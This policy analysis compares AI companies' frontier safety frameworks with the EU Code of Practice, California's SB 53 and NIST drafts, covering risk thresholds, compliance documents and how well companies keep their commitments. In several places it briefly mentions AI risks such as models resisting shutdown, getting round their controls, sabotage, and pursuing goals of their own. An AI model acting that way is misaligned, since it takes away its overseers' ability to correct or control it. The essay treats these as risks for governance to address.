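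Meta has so far offered its flagship model, Muse Wonder, only through its API and its own products, though it has published the weights of a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. The complaint that the Code suits closed models better than open ones is therefore a weaker reason for Meta to stay out of the Code than it would have been when its best models were open.

In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer not submitting its models for federal review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted the White House Accord by October. Meta accepted the Accord but not the EU Code of Practice. Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted the Code, attended the Accord's signing but did not sign.

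No major Chinese developer has signed the Code. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai are missing from the September 2026 signatory list. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists no Framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Several of the developers whose models are hardest to control after release, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, have not signed the Code. Both have published weights that anyone in Europe can download, so they have the same legal duties as OpenAI for any model with systemic risk. The Commission would have to establish how they meet those duties without a signature or, as of late 2025, a published Framework.

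### Two documents for each company

Some companies had Frameworks before the Code required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Seven of them (counting Google DeepMind as Google) have signed the Code or its safety chapter, and Meta is among the five that have not. Mistral has signed but isn't among the twelve. It could have given the AI Office a Framework without publishing one, because the Code does not always require a public summary.

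American state law is stricter about publication. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework on catastrophic risks. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, according to the trade news site Blockchain News.

In response, OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents. One is the company's own voluntary policy, and the other explains to regulators and the public how the company complies with the law.

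| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | Preparedness Framework, begun in 2023 and updated in April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, begun in 2023, version 3.4 since July 2026 |
| What its thresholds cover | Three areas, including biological and chemical weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research |
| If rivals release risky models | May adjust its safeguards | May weigh its own risk against theirs, with extra approval |
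| Compliance document | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 |
| Rules it is meant to satisfy | SB 53 and the Code | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" |
| Which of the Code's four risks it covers | All four, but without tiers for harmful manipulation | All four |
| NIST guidance the company mentions | The general AI Risk Management Framework | The general AI Risk Management Framework |

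OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest sign of the Code's influence. OpenAI describes it as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. Its risk definitions often repeat the Code's wording, such as defining loss of control as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI also promises to consider updating its reports on its most capable models every six months, and uses the Code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models.

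OpenAI sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier gives help that attackers could get from public sources, or assists an attack that uses known methods. A model in the middle tier lets small organisations attack on a much larger scale, for instance by automating the search for usable software flaws. A model reaches the top tier if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. These tiers describe capabilities, as the Code requires, though deciding whether a target is "hardened" still takes judgment.

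The document is weaker than the Code in three places:

- OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is a better way to deal with influence operations than testing beforehand, but the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks.
- OpenAI says that it "may" seek input from independent experts. Under the Code, an outside evaluation before release is normally compulsory.
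- The process covers models in use inside the company only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round its controls. The Code's rule on acceptable risk covers all development and use.

These gaps don't prove a breach, because the document is a summary and the AI Office may have a stricter version. But the public can't check, which is a drawback of the Code's reliance on confidential reports.

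### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published its compliance document about two weeks before SB 53 took effect and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said at the time that the document covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the list on its transparency hub also included harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic may have left manipulation out of its first announcement by oversight, but it probably added the subject later, likely because manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess.

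Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers fewer risks than the compliance document. It has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, and Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy. The voluntary policy requires more in other ways. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones, explaining why the benefits justify the risks. It must also commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the Code, most of this information goes only to the AI Office.

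Anthropic's voluntary policy has a looser timetable than the Code, however. The Code requires a report for each systemic-risk model around the time of its release. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, although it must separately analyse a public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tie some of their thresholds to a fixed date, which keeps rivals' later releases out of the baseline. For known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's baseline is what a well-resourced team could have done with the best AI models of 2023.

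Google DeepMind also updated its Framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) appears to describe this version, which has thresholds for CBRN and cyber risks and an "exploratory" one for harmful manipulation. According to the software company Future AGI, a later version also covers models that resist being shut down, which would bring Google's policy close to covering all four of the Code's risks. But both OpenAI and Google call their approach to manipulation exploratory, so companies have accepted it as a risk to address but are still working out how to measure it.

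### What if a rival releases something dangerous?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept the option to change their safeguards if competitors are less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The clause does not appear in OpenAI's 2026 compliance document.

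Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, seven months after the Code came out. Under earlier versions, it promised to bring its models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of others from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it no longer commits to taking the second group on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses development while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

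If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that rivals create, it must publish its reasoning, including how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a model's significant risks even if the model adds little to the total, so readers can see how much risk has built up.

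The policy is stricter when Anthropic is clearly ahead. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the policy commits the company to delaying development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

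GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favours honesty about these limits over promises that Anthropic would not keep, but raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

On 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a report by the civil society project CADE. The Code leaves unclear whether signatories may use competitors as a baseline for their safety measures, and the AI Office's answer partly settles this. But the answer is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which bars a signatory from proceeding with unacceptable risks and makes no exception for competitors' behaviour. A signatory could use the clause lawfully only if it could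 still show that the risk was acceptable. Otherwise, it would have to withhold the model, at least in Europe, whatever its voluntary policy allowed.

### What happens when a company releases a model?

A signatory's conduct when it releases a model should show whether outsiders tested the model, why the company accepted the risk, and whether it tried to break its own safeguards. The public record is better on why companies accepted the risk than on outside testing or attempts to break safeguards.

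When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy set a threshold for automated AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like, so it published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway.

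That is close to the Code's idea of a safety margin. But Anthropic had already promised such reports as part of its own voluntary policy when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, so we can infer little about the Code's influence from the decision.

Anthropic says it has worked with the British and American government institutes and with METR on outside testing. Where possible, it turns off data storage when outsiders test its models, which fits the Code's rule that companies may not keep evaluators' questions without permission, though Anthropic lists this practice under older G7 commitments. It also pays researchers who find weaknesses in the filters that block dangerous requests. This does test the safeguards, but a list of methods does not show how thoroughly the company used them on any one model.

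In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that it publishes a report with each major release and brings outside experts into its tests. In its compliance document, it adds that it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. This means applying stronger safeguards than the evidence strictly calls for. The Code requires the same caution, but OpenAI does not say whether it adopted this practice because of the Code.

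Companies outside the Code also test for dangerous abilities. Reflection, which isn't on the Commission's list of signatories, did so with its Beam model in 2026. Meta published no benchmarks with Muse Wonder, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, suggested that doubters try the model themselves. He was talking about performance rather than safety, but outsiders can't judge how close a model is to a dangerous threshold without test results.

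The Code may have had more effect on which models companies discuss with regulators. In April 2026, Anthropic was talking to the Commission about several models, including some for cybersecurity that it did not offer in the EU. A Commission spokesman said the Code obliged the company to assess and reduce risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). The AI Act by itself would have given the Commission a weaker basis for these talks, because most of its duties apply to models on the European market.

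Against this, OpenAI's failure to report its RubyGems incident may mean that a signatory missed one of the Code's clearest deadlines.

### How well do companies keep their promises?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' Frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, although Cohere has signed the Code. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

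The weakest areas include several that the Code covers:

- Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified.
- The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%.
- Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.
- Measures against loss of control were often research plans, not safeguards ready to use.

The researchers scored what companies wrote, not what they did. They gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, and their standard came largely from earlier work by SaferAI's own staff. A company could perform well with a vague policy or badly with a detailed one. The study appeared in December 2025, only months after the Code's duties began, so it is more useful as a baseline for measuring the Code's effects than as a judgment of them.

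Companies have also softened their policies over time. SaferAI researchers found several cases where revisions made commitments less specific or weaker without a clear justification. Anthropic has also softened its policy, although it announced the changes. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. It then lengthened the interval to six months. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. Two months later, the Code required signatories to include insiders in their security goals.

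The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had also kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, for which the Code now has detailed controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their Frameworks. Most of these documents are recent, companies publish little about their conduct, and there are no standard audits.

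### Did the Code change behaviour or write down existing habits?

The order of events supports the second answer. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI began its Preparedness Framework later that year. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, leading developers promised to publish Frameworks for severe risks, including the thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. The Code followed in July 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies had announced at least twelve Frameworks by late 2025, over half of them in 2025 itself, but many of those came out before the Code was final.

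Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not assess whether the companies complied, and a passage can be relevant without being as demanding as the measure. Still, much of what the drafters proposed was clearly already familiar to developers.

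The companies agree. When it announced it would sign, Anthropic said the Code's Frameworks built on its own policy, and OpenAI says the Code builds on work it had already done. They have an interest in saying so, because it makes them look responsible and suggests that regulators needn't ask for more, but the dates support their claims.

There is also evidence that developers changed their practices. The clearest example is harmful manipulation. Anthropic and Google both seem to have added this risk after the Code appeared, and OpenAI defined it in a document written partly for the Code. SB 53 is a less likely cause because it deals with catastrophes such as mass deaths and very large financial losses, while the Code specifically covers influence on public opinion and elections. OpenAI has also given the board of its Irish subsidiary formal oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes, which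 it would have had little reason to do without European law.

For the other subjects, it's hard to separate the Code's influence from that of California's SB 53, which also requires a Framework and, unlike the Code, requires developers to publish it. SB 53 explicitly covers models used only internally, while the AI Act's research exemption leaves their coverage open to dispute. Anthropic published its compliance document just before the California deadline, which makes SB 53 the more likely trigger. OpenAI published its document about nine weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine, which is weak evidence of the Code's influence.

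The two laws also give companies different incentives. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own Frameworks, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little and to use phrases such as "may consider". Under the Code, the AI Office can object to a Framework that is too vague. That should push companies towards more specific commitments, but only if the office has time to read the Frameworks closely.

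A rule that only records what developers already do can still matter. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning voluntary commitments as models improve or competition grows. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its own voluntary policy and dropped a promise from it, which it could do without breaking the law. It can't drop the Code's rule on acceptable risk in the same way unless it withdraws its signature and finds another way to meet the Article 55 duties.

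On present evidence, the Code has changed what large companies write and whom they report to more than how they test models or decide to release them. Evidence of deeper change would include more companies appointing an independent risk executive, running regular internal audits, and delaying releases because their risk tiers required it. Repeating SaferAI's study would reveal the first two, but delayed releases may remain in confidential reports unless the AI Office or a company discloses them.

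### Can anything be traced to the NIST drafts?

NIST's drafts of AI 800-1 appeared too late to shape the first Frameworks, because Anthropic had published its policy ten months before the first draft. They could have influenced the many Frameworks that companies announced in 2025, but OpenAI's compliance document does not mention AI 800-1. It refers instead to NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, the international management standard ISO 42001 and METR's idea of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic also mentions its work with NIST on the general framework.

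Developers looking for a template had little reason to start from the drafts either. In August 2025, METR (2025) published an example Framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter and to a lesser extent on existing company policies.

Some of NIST's ideas appear in company documents. As NIST recommends, OpenAI compares a model's help with what attackers could get without it, builds scenarios of how harm could happen, and adjusts its safeguards to the way it releases a model. But the first Frameworks and the Code contain similar ideas, so we can't tell from the similarity whether a company took them from NIST.

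The institute has influenced developers more clearly through its testing than through the drafts it wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic both name it among the organisations they work with on evaluations, and it kept that role after the change of administration, when the drafts stalled.
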